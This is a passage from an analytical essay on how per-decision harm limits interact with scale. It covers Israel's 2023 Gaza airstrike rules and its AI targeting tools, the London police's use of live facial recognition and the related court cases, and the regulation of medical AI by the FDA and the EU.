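The order of 7 October also widened the range of targets. Mid-ranking officers could now strike the lowest-ranking fighters, lookouts, and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds. Small warning shots on the roof, which had given residents time to leave, became optional and then rare. A senior officer told the Times that the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat. According to Ynetnews, he added that the military needed thousands of strikes in a short time, so senior command had to delegate the authority to approve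 them.

In its reply to the Times, the Israeli military acknowledged that it had changed its rules, but said its forces had "consistently been employing means and methods that adhere to the rules of law". It called the war "unprecedented", citing the scale of the Hamas attack, the fighters hiding among civilians, and the tunnels under Gaza. Two Americans, General Charles Wald and the former army lawyer Geoffrey Corn, complained in The Daily Wire that the Times had invited "an invalid inference" about Israel's intentions. A limit of 20 is not an instruction to kill 20 people, and each strike still had to meet the legal test of proportionality, but officers could now approve strikes on their own authority that the earlier limits would usually have ruled out.

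The military struck homes of the family of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, under both sets of rules. In 2014 it telephoned two of his neighbours and dropped a small projectile on his house before destroying it. Everyone escaped, including him. On 10 October 2023 the military struck his siblings' home without warning while he was visiting. The precision-guided one-ton bomb hit the intended house and killed him, 20 of his relatives and at least one neighbour.

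### How AI increased the supply of targets

In earlier wars, Israeli officers worked through a "target bank", a database of hundreds of militants and sites that analysts had already checked. In 2023 the air force used up much of it within days. Most intelligence units then had to locate tens of thousands of low-ranking militants, with very little time for each.

The Israeli military started with databases, one of them code-named Lavender, that listed suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses. Automated systems, including one called the Gospel, compared these records with intercepted calls, satellite images and phone signals. When a phone seemed to be near its owner's home, the software flagged it and recorded its calls. Arabic-speaking soldiers then listened to the calls to decide whether they had found a wanted man.

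Checks on targets varied by unit. Some officers would confirm a target only if they heard him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers told the Times that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denies that this was its policy and says AI was only ever the starting point for human verification. *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a review of six conflicts for the Norwegian Refugee Council, concludes that AI-assisted systems produce targets faster than people can validate them.

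Faster searching and a higher limit reinforce each other. A search that matches phones to home addresses tends to find people at home, often with their families. Under a limit of zero or five, officers would have had to reject many of these targets or wait until the man was alone outside. Suppose the military finds ten targets a day and every strike uses its full allowance. A limit of five then puts 50 civilians a day at risk. Raising only the limit to 20 increases that to 200, finding 100 targets a day under the original limit increases it to 500, and doing both increases it to 2,000. The real figures are unknown, so nobody can say how many of the deaths in Gaza resulted from the order and how many from the technology.

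Weapons became less precise as the pace increased. By November the air force had dropped so many one-ton bombs that it was running short of guidance kits, and pilots had to use unguided bombs. Two senior officials also said that the air force used one-ton bombs to destroy whole office towers when a smaller munition could have killed the target. If that is right, the duty to take precautions should have ruled out those bombs regardless of the casualty limit.

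### How officers estimated who was inside

Before a strike, officers had to estimate how many civilians it would endanger. In the most careful assessments, they hacked the target's phone to hear who was with him, or tried to trace the phones of everyone who had lived in the building, which could take more than an hour. Early in the war they often lacked the time for this. Seventeen soldiers and officials described a quicker method that officers routinely used instead.

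The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks in size. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector with pre-war levels to estimate what share of the residents remained. Officers then assumed that people had left each building at the same rate:

$$\text{estimated civilians} = \text{pre-war residents of the building} \times \text{share still in the sector}$$

This formula fails when people who have fled one home crowd into another. On 16 November 2023 a strike hit the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City. The military says it was aiming at a Hamas tunnel. Sixteen people had lived in the house before the war, but dozens of relatives had since joined them, and 52 people were inside. At least 42 died, according to two brothers who survived.

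Kingsley does not report the military's estimate for that strike, but the neighbourhood was largely empty. If a quarter of its residents remained, the formula would give four civilians, which is below even the older limit of five. If nobody had left, it would give 16, still below 20.

The limit applies to the estimate, so any error in the estimate changes what the limit allows. If officers count only a quarter of the people present, a limit of 20 permits strikes that endanger 80. A daily limit adds up the same estimates, so at that rate of undercounting, a total of 500 on paper would mean 2,000 people. Random errors partly cancel over many strikes, but a method that regularly misses displaced families keeps undercounting.

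Even if casualty estimates are right on average, a limit can allow strikes that exceed it. Suppose two houses each hold 25 civilians, and officers estimate 15 in one and 35 in the other. A limit of 20 would allow only the strike on the first house, where they underestimated the harm.

Officers could have discovered such errors by counting the dead after each strike, but 11 of those involved in choosing targets said the military rarely tried to do so. From November, senior American special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was badly inaccurate. Israeli air force analysts asked for more drone surveillance, but little or nothing changed for several weeks. The military did not address the model in its reply to the Times.

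Estimates also went out of date. In mid-November the air force tried to kill a money changer seven hours after anyone had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

### What the daily limit could have done

As with any per-decision limit, the harm that the per-strike limit allows in a day rises with every additional strike.

| Strikes in a day | Most civilians endangered at 20 per strike | Highest average per strike with the daily limit of 500 |
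|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 20 |
| 25 | 500 | 20 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 5 |
| 250 | 5,000 | 2 |

The daily limit adds no restriction until there are more than 25 strikes a day. Above that, it works like a per-strike limit that tightens as the number of daily strikes rises. *At the Outer Limits of the Right of Self-Defence and Beyond* (Kreß, 2026) notes that Israel put the number of bombs it dropped between 7 and 12 October at 6,000, which is about 1,000 a day. If an average strike used four bombs, which is only a guess, there were 250 strikes a day. The daily limit would then have allowed an average of two civilians per strike, which is close to pre-war practice, while the per-strike limit allowed 20.

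These limits are ceilings, and many strikes must have endangered fewer people. Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters, counted more than 15,000 deaths in the first two months, or about 250 a day. A daily limit of 500 might therefore have stopped strikes only on the worst days, although the number endangered could have been well above the number killed. The ministry did report occasional daily tolls above 500 after the limit ended, but it is unclear how many of the dead were civilians or whether they had all died that day. Because a daily limit resets every midnight, officers could also endanger 15,000 civilians in a month without breaking it.

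Military officials described the daily limit as a precaution to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, the law of war scholar who wrote that precision had widened the range of targets, told the Times he worried that mid-ranking officers might see the limit of 500 as a quota they had to reach. Ynetnews reported his concern as being about a quota of *permissible* deaths, which is milder because officers do not have to use all of an allowance.

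A daily limit could encourage Schmitt's reading, because any unused part does not carry over to the next day. Five officers also said that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day. But the Times quotes nobody who treated 500 endangered civilians as a goal, and the limit did not last long enough to test the idea. After it was removed, officers could approve as many strikes as they believed were lawful.

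### Strategic proportionality

No treaty required Israel to set a daily limit or forbade it to lift one. Lubell and Cohen (2020) argued in *Strategic Proportionality* that international law needs a test for the total harm of a war. The law on how armies fight applies to each attack separately. The law on when states may use force covers the war as a whole, but lawyers often apply it only to the decision to start fighting, and it was written for wars between states. In a long war against an armed group, every attack can therefore be lawful while civilian deaths reach what Lubell and Cohen call "intolerable figures". After the 2014 war in Gaza, Israel argued that it had no duty to assess total civilian deaths if it could justify each operation.

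They propose that the overall harm of a war must not outweigh its legitimate strategic aims. Harm would include damage that no single attack causes, such as mental illness after years of bombardment or economic collapse. The test would apply throughout the war and to every party, including armed groups and governments fighting inside their own borders.

Lubell and Cohen separate this from the question of whether force is necessary. They imagine a police officer who can stop a driver for a traffic offence only by shooting him. The shot is necessary to stop him, but grossly disproportionate. Similarly, a bombing campaign might be the only way to defeat an enemy and still kill too many people.

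Political leaders and the high command would apply the test, not pilots or field commanders. They would apply it when they first decide to use force, and again when they approve a weapon or targeting policy that greatly changes the likely harm. Lubell and Cohen mention new "target banks" as an example, so the order of 7 October would clearly have called for a review. Leaders would also have to reassess the balance at their regular strategy meetings.

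The strategic proportionality test differs from the daily limit mainly in that it contains no number. The limit of 500 a day was easy to check but had no stated connection to anything Israel hoped to achieve. Strategic proportionality weighs harm against those aims and leaves leaders to judge how much is too much.

Lubell and Cohen propose the test as *lex ferenda*, law that ought to develop, and find some support for it in what states do. Governments often end wars without winning them, as the United States did in Vietnam and Israel did in Lebanon in 2000. This is weak evidence of a legal rule, because both governments were also losing their own soldiers. Lubell and Cohen's better argument is that many official statements call a whole campaign "disproportionate", which makes little sense if the law covers only single attacks. Researchers at five institutions, led by the University of Essex,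 where Lubell teaches, are now working on rules for cumulative civilian harm, according to the University of Oxford.

### Objections to a test of overall harm

Existing law may already cover much of this. In *Jus ad Bellum Applicability During ‘Ongoing Armed Conflicts’* (2025), Gal Cohen argues that the law on the use of force continues to apply after a war begins. States invoked it during the Vietnam, Falklands and Iran-Iraq wars. Israel has taken the view that an ongoing conflict makes a fresh justification unnecessary, but Gal Cohen found no other state that agrees.

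If he is right, the law already covers the whole of a war of self-defence, although its content is disputed. On one reading, a state may use as much force as it needs to end the attack on it, whatever the total harm to civilians. On another, it must stop once that harm becomes too great. Kreß thinks states avoid endorsing the stricter reading partly because it could oblige them to stop fighting before they are safe. He argues that it applies at least where, as in Gaza, an armed group attacks from territory whose people are not responsible for the attack. Even then, the law on the use of force would not bind Hamas, because it applies only to states, and it would not cover most civil wars, so a new test would add most in those cases.

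War aims are also too vague to measure harm against. If Israel's aim was to destroy Hamas completely, almost any amount of force could serve it while Hamas survived. If the aim was to disable the units and leaders behind the attack of 7 October, Israel might have had to stop much earlier. A government sets its own aims, so it can loosen the test by choosing a broader one. Gal Cohen adds that it is "virtually impossible" to compare actual deaths with benefits a state only expects.

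Assessments of the Gaza war differ accordingly. *There is Nothing Left*, a law review article, accepts that removing Hamas from power was a legitimate aim. An essay in Lawfare argues that it was clear right after the October attack that Israel could not achieve this without excessive harm. Kreß had serious doubts early on, but thought a finding of excessive harm became inevitable only in March 2025, when Israel ended a ceasefire and stopped humanitarian aid. All three applied a test of overall harm, yet their answers are about 17 months apart. When critics complain that such a test is subjective, Lubell and Cohen reply that the per-attack rule is subjective too and still rules out extreme cases.

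A test of total harm could also excuse individual attacks that are excessive. The strike on Biari killed at least 125 other people, a quarter of the former daily limit. Leaders who look only at the whole campaign might treat such a strike as a small part of an acceptable total. They might also use broad aims, such as national morale, to defend an attack with little military value of its own. Lubell and Cohen foresaw this and insist that every attack must still pass the existing rule, even if the war as a whole passes the test.

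## Live facial recognition by London's police

Human rights law has its own proportionality test, and English judges have had to decide how it applies when police intrude very slightly on a very large number of people. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses live facial recognition to look for wanted people in crowds. In the year to September 2025, it scanned more than three million faces and recorded ten false alerts. Nearly all of the faces belonged to people who were not on any police list.

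The technology can cause two kinds of harm. Officers may stop someone the software has mistaken for a suspect, which happens less often as the software improves. The software also takes biometric measurements of everyone else who walks past. That intrusion occurs even if the software makes no mistakes, and every deployment adds to it.

### The watchlist and the match threshold

Before a deployment, officers compile a watchlist, mainly from custody photographs. The software converts each photograph into numbers that describe the face. Cameras on a van or lamppost then film passers-by. The software converts each face it detects in the same way and scores its similarity to every face on the watchlist. If a score reaches a set value, called the match threshold, the software alerts an officer, who looks at both pictures and decides whether colleagues nearby should stop the person.

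Police can adjust the threshold. Lowering it produces more false alerts, and raising it lets more wanted people pass unrecognised. A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because each extra entry adds another chance of a mistaken match.

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) measured how often the software that the Met and South Wales Police were then using missed people on a watchlist and how often it gave false alerts. Mansfield's team at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, sent test subjects through the crowds at five police deployments in 2022, then ran the footage against watchlists that included them. At the default threshold of 0.6, the software recognised them 89% of the time. It gave a false alert for about one face in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and about one in 60,000 with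 a watchlist of 1,000.

With watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000, an earlier version recognised 72% of its targets and gave a false alert for one face in 1,000. If false alerts rise in proportion to the length of the list, as the newer results suggest, the newer version would give 15 to 30 times fewer false alerts on lists of that size.

The threshold also affected who was wrongly flagged. At 0.64 there were no false alerts, even with a list of 178,000 faces. At 0.58 and below, significantly more black subjects than white or Asian ones had false alerts. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.6 or higher where possible.

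### Whether total false alerts rose

South Wales Police ran an early trial of the technology. An officer who reviewed about a year of it counted 290 alerts, 208 of them false, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020). The Met's error rate is far lower, at 0.0003% for the year to September 2025, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, put the false alerts for "last year" at 12 in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. British Transport Police had a single false match in a London rail trial, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

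| Force and period | Faces scanned | False alerts | Faces per false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Wales Police, mid-2017 to June 2018 | At most about 500,000 | 208 | At most about 2,400 |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | Over 300,000 |
| Met, "last year" (apparently 2025) | Over 3 million | 12 | Over 250,000 |
| British Transport Police, London trial | Over 500,000 | 1 | Over 500,000 |

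The Met scanned at least six times as many faces as South Wales Police had and recorded about a twentieth as many false alerts. Accuracy improved faster than scanning grew, unlike in the worked example at the start, where total harm rose even as each act became less harmful. The comparison is rough because the two forces worked in different places, used different watchlists and may count alerts differently. The Met's watchlists have been longer, though, which should have given it more false alerts.

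The Met's two counts of false alerts cannot establish a trend. If "last year" means 2025, the periods they cover overlap by about nine months, and the difference between 10 and 12 could easily be chance. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that more than 3.5 million faces were scanned in 2025. That would make the rate about 3.4 false alerts per million faces, almost the same as in the year to September.

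At the rate Mansfield measured for a watchlist of 10,000, three million faces would have produced about 500 false alerts. The Met may have had only ten because it used newer software, shorter lists or a higher threshold. A higher threshold would also have let more wanted people pass undetected. Those misses can't be counted from police records, because a person the software fails to recognise triggers no alert.

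Eight of the ten false alerts involved black people. The Met said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, but its significance depends on the racial make-up of the crowd. If false alerts fell on passers-by at random in a crowd that was one-fifth black, eight or more out of ten would involve black people less than once in 10,000 times. The chance rises above one in 20 only if about half the crowd is black. Some deployments may have been in areas with crowds like that, and the make-up of the watchlist also matters.

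The Met cannot look up who was in the crowd, because the software deletes the data of everyone it does not match. The Court of Appeal recognised the same problem in 2020. A South Wales officer had argued that the software showed no racial bias because 98.5% of the people it wrongly flagged were "white north European", but the judges said this proved little without data on the ethnic make-up of everyone scanned. Deletion protects privacy but makes bias harder to measure, so controlled tests such as Mansfield's are necessary.

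### Why an error limit cannot restrain scanning

A limit on false alerts per face scanned, like the aviation limit on failures per flight-hour, permits any amount of activity.

A limit on total errors would do little better. Suppose the law allowed each force ten false alerts a year.

| Faces per false alert | False alerts from 3 million faces | Faces a force could scan within the limit |
|---|---|---|
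| 1,000 (software before 2022) | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 6,000 (2022 test, watchlist of 10,000) | 500 | 60,000 |
| 60,000 (2022 test, watchlist of 1,000) | 50 | 600,000 |
| 300,000 (Met, year to September 2025) | 10 | 3 million |

The limit would have severely restricted scanning with the older software, but at the Met's recent error rate it allows 300 times as much. With perfect software, police could scan everyone in London every day without adding any errors to the total. A total limit therefore has to count the harm it is meant to prevent, and the number of errors is a poor measure of intrusion.

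The railway trial scanned more than half a million faces with one false match, so it would have passed almost any test of accuracy. But it cost £320,000, and Liang reports that no arrests came directly from facial recognition.

### The Bridges judgment

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. Police may interfere with it only if the law gives them a sufficiently clear basis and the interference is proportionate. English judges decide proportionality by asking four questions:

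1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to that aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have served the aim without unacceptably compromising it?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

In the law of war, the third question, about less harmful alternatives, falls under the duty to take precautions rather than under proportionality. A camera van outside a station clearly has an important aim, finding people wanted for violent crimes, and recognising their faces serves it. Officers would then ask whether patrols carrying photographs could do nearly as well, and whether the likely arrests justify scanning everyone who passes.

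Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, took South Wales Police to court over two deployments of live facial recognition in Cardiff, one in a shopping street in December 2017 and the other outside a defence exhibition the following March. He won in the Court of Appeal in 2020, mainly because the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The judges also found that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased. After these findings, they did not need to decide whether the scanning was proportionate, but they gave their view that it was.

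His lawyers had argued that the court should weigh the intrusion on everyone present, not only on him. The Court of Appeal answered that his claim was about his own rights. It added that the effect on each of the others was equally negligible, and that weighing these effects was "not a question of simple multiplication", so a very slight effect does not gain weight because more people experience it.

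This reasoning is partly sound, since nobody experiences the combined effect of half a million brief scans. But the judges weighed the benefits to the whole community against the intrusion on one man. By that method, scanning 100,000 people is no more intrusive than scanning 100 and will probably lead to more arrests, so a larger deployment looks more proportionate than a small one. The reasoning also doesn't address repeated scans of the same person, such as a commuter who passes a camera every day and could be scanned hundreds of times a year.

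However, the judges thought that when somebody challenges a "general measure", such as a policy or an Act of Parliament, it might be right to weigh the impact on everyone it affects.

### The challenge by Thompson and Carlo

In 2024, near London Bridge, the Met's software matched Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, then challenged the general policy on live facial recognition that the Met adopted in September 2024. The case reached the High Court in 2026.

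The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The policy limits live facial recognition to hotspots for crime or missing persons, security operations such as those for major events, and places where intelligence suggests a wanted person is likely to be. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise each deployment. The judges held that these rules fixed the faults found in the Bridges case.

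The judges did not rule on whether the total amount of scanning was proportionate, because Thompson and Carlo had argued only that the policy gave officers too much discretion. For the same reason, they excluded expert reports on how much of London the policy covered. Page (2026) observes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, on the day of the judgment, that an appeal would follow.

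Under its policy, the Met must assess whether each deployment is proportionate, including whether it might deter people from protesting. But it assesses deployments one at a time, so the total can keep growing. Better accuracy probably makes the assessment easier to pass, because officers can expect more arrests and fewer mistaken stops. As with airstrikes, only records of past refusals could confirm this. Scanning has also increased because the government has spent £11 million to triple the number of camera vans available to forces in England and Wales.

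### Arrests, deletion and privacy

The police defend live facial recognition mainly by citing arrests. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of them of people involved in violence against women and girls. The 962 made up about two-thirds of all the arrests the Met had made with the technology since it began operational use in 2020. By April 2026 the total had passed 2,100. The Met says that no false alert led to an arrest in the year to September 2025, that an officer checks every match, and that the software immediately deletes the biometric data of people it does not match.

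Between October 2025 and March 2026 the Met tried cameras on lampposts in Croydon, in south London. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), more than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier, but without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused.

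Critics object to police checking people's faces against a list, however accurate the check is. Big Brother Watch (2023) called the technology "suspicionless mass surveillance that turns us into walking ID cards". Dadge argues in *Facial recognition policing* that accuracy is only one of many problems. Deleting the data limits what police can do with it later, but by then they have already checked the person.

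Carlo's main concern is the "chilling effect" on people who might otherwise join a protest. This is a better response to the court's point about multiplication than adding up scans. Someone can avoid a single van, but not cameras on every route to a demonstration. The harm comes from the size of the network, so assessing one deployment at a time is likely to miss it.

The government says its consultation found strong support for police use of the technology, along with demands for stronger safeguards. Polling described in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) found that most Londoners have concerns about the technology, including errors, racial bias and privacy.

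### Legislation in 2026

Britain still has no law specifically for police facial recognition. The government consulted on one between December 2025 and February 2026 and published its plans on 4 November. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises independent testing for bias, a code of practice and a watchdog that could seek an injunction against a force that breaks the rules. None of the announced measures limits how many faces police may scan.

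The proposal most likely to restrain scanning would allow facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". Its effect depends largely on how Parliament words it. If the 10,000 people on a watchlist moved around a city of nine million like everyone else, about 11 of every 10,000 passers-by would be on the list. Nearly every busy street would then meet the condition, and a longer watchlist would make it even easier to meet.

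William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asked what the measures of necessity and proportionality would be. When he published the statement on 17 November, the government had not yet put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament. The Met had already announced in June that it would install cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) accused police of "rushing ahead" without regulation.

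## Risk classes for medical AI

As software for detecting tumours in scans improves, it makes fewer errors per use, but people tend to use it more, so total errors can rise. The same is true of software for finding wanted faces in a crowd. With scans, though, more errors don't always mean more harm, because a patient whose scan nobody reads may be worse off than one whose scan the software misreads.

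Regulators decide once for each medical product whether it may be sold, and hospitals can then use it on any number of patients. The product's risk class determines how much evidence regulators require before they approve it, so the class works as a per-decision limit.

### How a device gets its class

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three risk classes. AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to reclassify CAD software to class II* gives medical gloves (class I), CT scanners (class II) and stents (class III) as examples. Every device must meet general controls, such as quality rules for manufacturing. Class II devices must also meet special controls for their type, such as particular tests or warnings. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to demonstrate that the device is safe and effective.

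A new kind of device automatically starts in class III, however harmless it is. The FDA can move it to a lower class if general and special controls would give "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. To decide this, the FDA judges whether the known risks are manageable and does not apply a maximum error rate.

The European Union has four classes of medical device: I, IIa, IIb and III. A device's class depends on its intended purpose and inherent risk, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules*. Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation is the main provision for software. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs in class IIa, unless those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery (class IIb), or could cause death or irreversible harm (class III). Manufacturers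 of most class I devices certify their own products. An independent testing organisation, called a notified body, must assess devices in class IIa and above.

Under Rule 11, a program's class depends on how bad a wrong decision could be, not on how often the software is wrong. A program that misreads one scan in 1,000 is in the same class as one that misreads one in ten if both inform the same decision. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't automatically lower a product's class, whereas greater precision can lower the rank of the officer who must approve an airstrike. Accuracy helps later, when the manufacturer has to show that the product is good enough to sell.

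### Comparison with a device already on sale

Most class II devices reach the American market through a 510(k) application. The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device it chooses from those already legally on sale. Both devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. For software that marks suspicious areas on scans, the FDA has suggested that running both programs on the same representative set of images may be enough.

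When each new program is compared with an earlier one, called its predicate, the standard can fall over time. These comparisons often allow a small margin because tests on a limited number of images have sampling error. If each program could miss one percentage point more tumours than its predicate, the miss rate could rise from 10% to 15% over five generations, with every program passing. Manufacturers can also choose an old predicate, so better products on the market don't automatically raise the standard.

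For software that marks suspicious areas, the FDA limits this drift with a special control that requires the manufacturer to show that clinicians read scans better with the program than without it. The unaided clinician is a steadier baseline, so if each new program were slightly worse than the last, one would eventually fail the comparison.

### Probability and severity under ISO 14971

Manufacturers of medical devices in every class commonly follow ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management of such devices. A manufacturer lists the ways its device could hurt someone and estimates the probability and severity of each harm. It compares these estimates with its own criteria and reduces the risks that don't meet them. Finally, it judges whether the device's overall remaining risk is acceptable given the benefits. The standard contains no universal figure for acceptable risk.

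Suppose a manufacturer accepts serious harm from a missed finding if it happens less than once in 10,000 scans. A program that causes such harm once in 5,000 scans fails, but a later version that causes it once in 20,000 scans passes. If hospitals use that version on ten million scans a year, 500 patients suffer serious harm. The version would fail under a limit of 100 serious harms a year, so whether it is accepted depends on whether the manufacturer sets the limit per scan or per year.

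The standard also requires manufacturers to collect information after launch and reconsider their estimates, and European law adds a version of the duty to reduce harm. Both apply to each manufacturer's device separately, so if fifty companies sell similar programs, no company has to add up the harm from all fifty.

### From class III to class II

In June 1998 the FDA approved R2 Technology's M1000 ImageChecker, which marked areas of a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. It was in class III, as were later programs that did the same for breast ultrasound, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay. By 2018 the FDA had approved 11 such programs.

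That June the agency proposed moving them all to class II. The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2018) gives several reasons. Staff had reviewed such software for 20 years, knew its risks and believed that special controls could manage them. Similar programs for CT scans were already in class II, and none had been recalled. The class III programs had three recalls and one reported problem in two decades. Only one of those recalls came in the last ten years, and it happened because a company had sold its device without approval. The agency also wanted to reduce costs for manufacturers and get products to patients sooner, but it didn't claim that the software had become more accurate.

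The change took effect on 21 February 2020. The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote that manufacturers could now use a "far less onerous" 510(k) instead of premarket approval.

The decision rested on a thin safety record. One commenter asked the FDA to require data from clinical use. The FDA refused in its final order, *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), replying that it had not required such studies in nearly 20 years and had seen no signals that they were necessary. But such signals are unlikely to appear if nobody has to look for them. If the software fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist also misses it, the patient may not find out for years, and nobody may think to blame the software.

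The FDA did cite a study of large-scale use, *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection* (Fenton, Xing and colleagues, 2013), which covered older American women on Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The share of their mammograms read with computer-aided detection software rose from about 4% in 2001 to about 60% in 2006, while the software was in the strictest risk class. Among women without breast cancer, those whose clinics used the software were more likely to have follow-up scans and biopsies. Clinics that bought it may have differed in other ways, so the study can't prove that the software caused the additional biopsies.

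The effect of the 2020 change on the number of products is harder to establish. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) route in 2025, but that total includes kinds of software that were never among the 11. For example, software that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue has been in class II since February 2018, as the FDA (2020) recorded in a separate order.

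### The Harrison.ai petition

In October 2025, Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on behalf of Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, to exempt programs that detect or diagnose disease on scans and programs that sort scans by urgency. According to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*, the exemption would have let a manufacturer with one cleared product launch a similar one without a new 510(k).

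The press release *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI* presents the proposed exemption as a change in when scrutiny happens. The products would have stayed in class II, and manufacturers would have had to monitor them in use and train users. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) pointed out that the exemption would also cover entirely new products. It added that manufacturers had trained most imaging models on past data alone, and that trials following patients forward in time were still relatively rare.

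The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. It had looked at several years of applications for one type of scan-reading software and found that reviewers had put every one on hold, at least partly because of problems with the test methods or results. Many of the manufacturers already had a cleared product of this kind.

This sort of evidence is missing from the airstrike and facial recognition cases, where records of refusals are secret or don't exist. It is still incomplete, because a hold is a request for more information and Carey doesn't report how many of the products were unsafe and how many merely had poor paperwork. But the holds are good evidence that experienced manufacturers submit inadequate tests.

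The petition had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a program's performance changed. The FDA disagreed, because when software marks an area on a screening mammogram, a doctor often can't tell whether the mark is right without a biopsy. This reasoning weakens the agency's 2018 argument, because if doctors can't easily see the errors, ten years without reports is little evidence of how many there were.

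### The January 2026 guidance

Some medical software is legally not a device at all. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals escapes regulation if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from the body.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision without dictating it.
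4. It lets the professional check the basis for the advice.

In 2022 the FDA said that software failed the third condition if it gave a single recommendation or a patient's risk of a particular disease. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, relaxed this position. The FDA will not enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A program that estimates the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can therefore be sold without review, but not if it predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours.

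Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner who announced the change, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA didn't invite public comment first. The two lawyers think the agency used to be too cautious about low-risk software, but they wonder whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) treats the change as a softer stance within the same overall approach.

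Covington's view fits scan-reading AI better, because any program that analyses a medical image still fails the first condition. The change matters more for risk scores. If the FDA doesn't enforce the device rules, it probably also loses most of the reports through which it would learn of harm.

### The European reform

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the EU's medical device rules. According to Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, the proposal was meant to address unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks, uncertainty for companies and delays for patients. It would rewrite Rule 11, and lawyers disagree about how medical software would then be classified. Gleiss Lutz, a German firm, expects medical software to fall generally into class I, which it calls a fundamental change. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical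 devices regulation* concludes that almost all of it would stay in class IIa or higher.

This disagreement matters because products that drop to class I, the lowest class, would no longer need a notified body's assessment, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025). A Commission official, Al Khayat, told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that the aim was to match a program's class to its clinical risk and avoid high classes where the effect on patients is limited. She admitted that the table of risk categories was hard to put into legal wording. Given that aim, software that looks for cancer would probably stay above class I.

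Parliament's health committee has kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote in December.

| Change | Effect on AI that reads scans | Main reasons given | Position on 5 December 2026 |
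|---|---|---|---|
| US reclassification | Class III to class II for software that marks suspicious areas | Review experience, few reported problems, lower costs | In force since February 2020 |
| Harrison.ai petition | No new 510(k) for some manufacturers | Better access to new products | Denied in April 2026 |
| US decision-support guidance | None | Less regulation, more innovation | Current, but not legally binding |
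| EU reform | Disputed | Lower costs, classes closer to clinical risk | Awaiting a vote in Parliament |

Nobody who changed these rules, or tried to, gave better software performance as the main reason, though it may have made regulators more comfortable. By contrast, in the worked example at the start, the limit stayed the same and more acts came to fall within it.

### More scans and more errors

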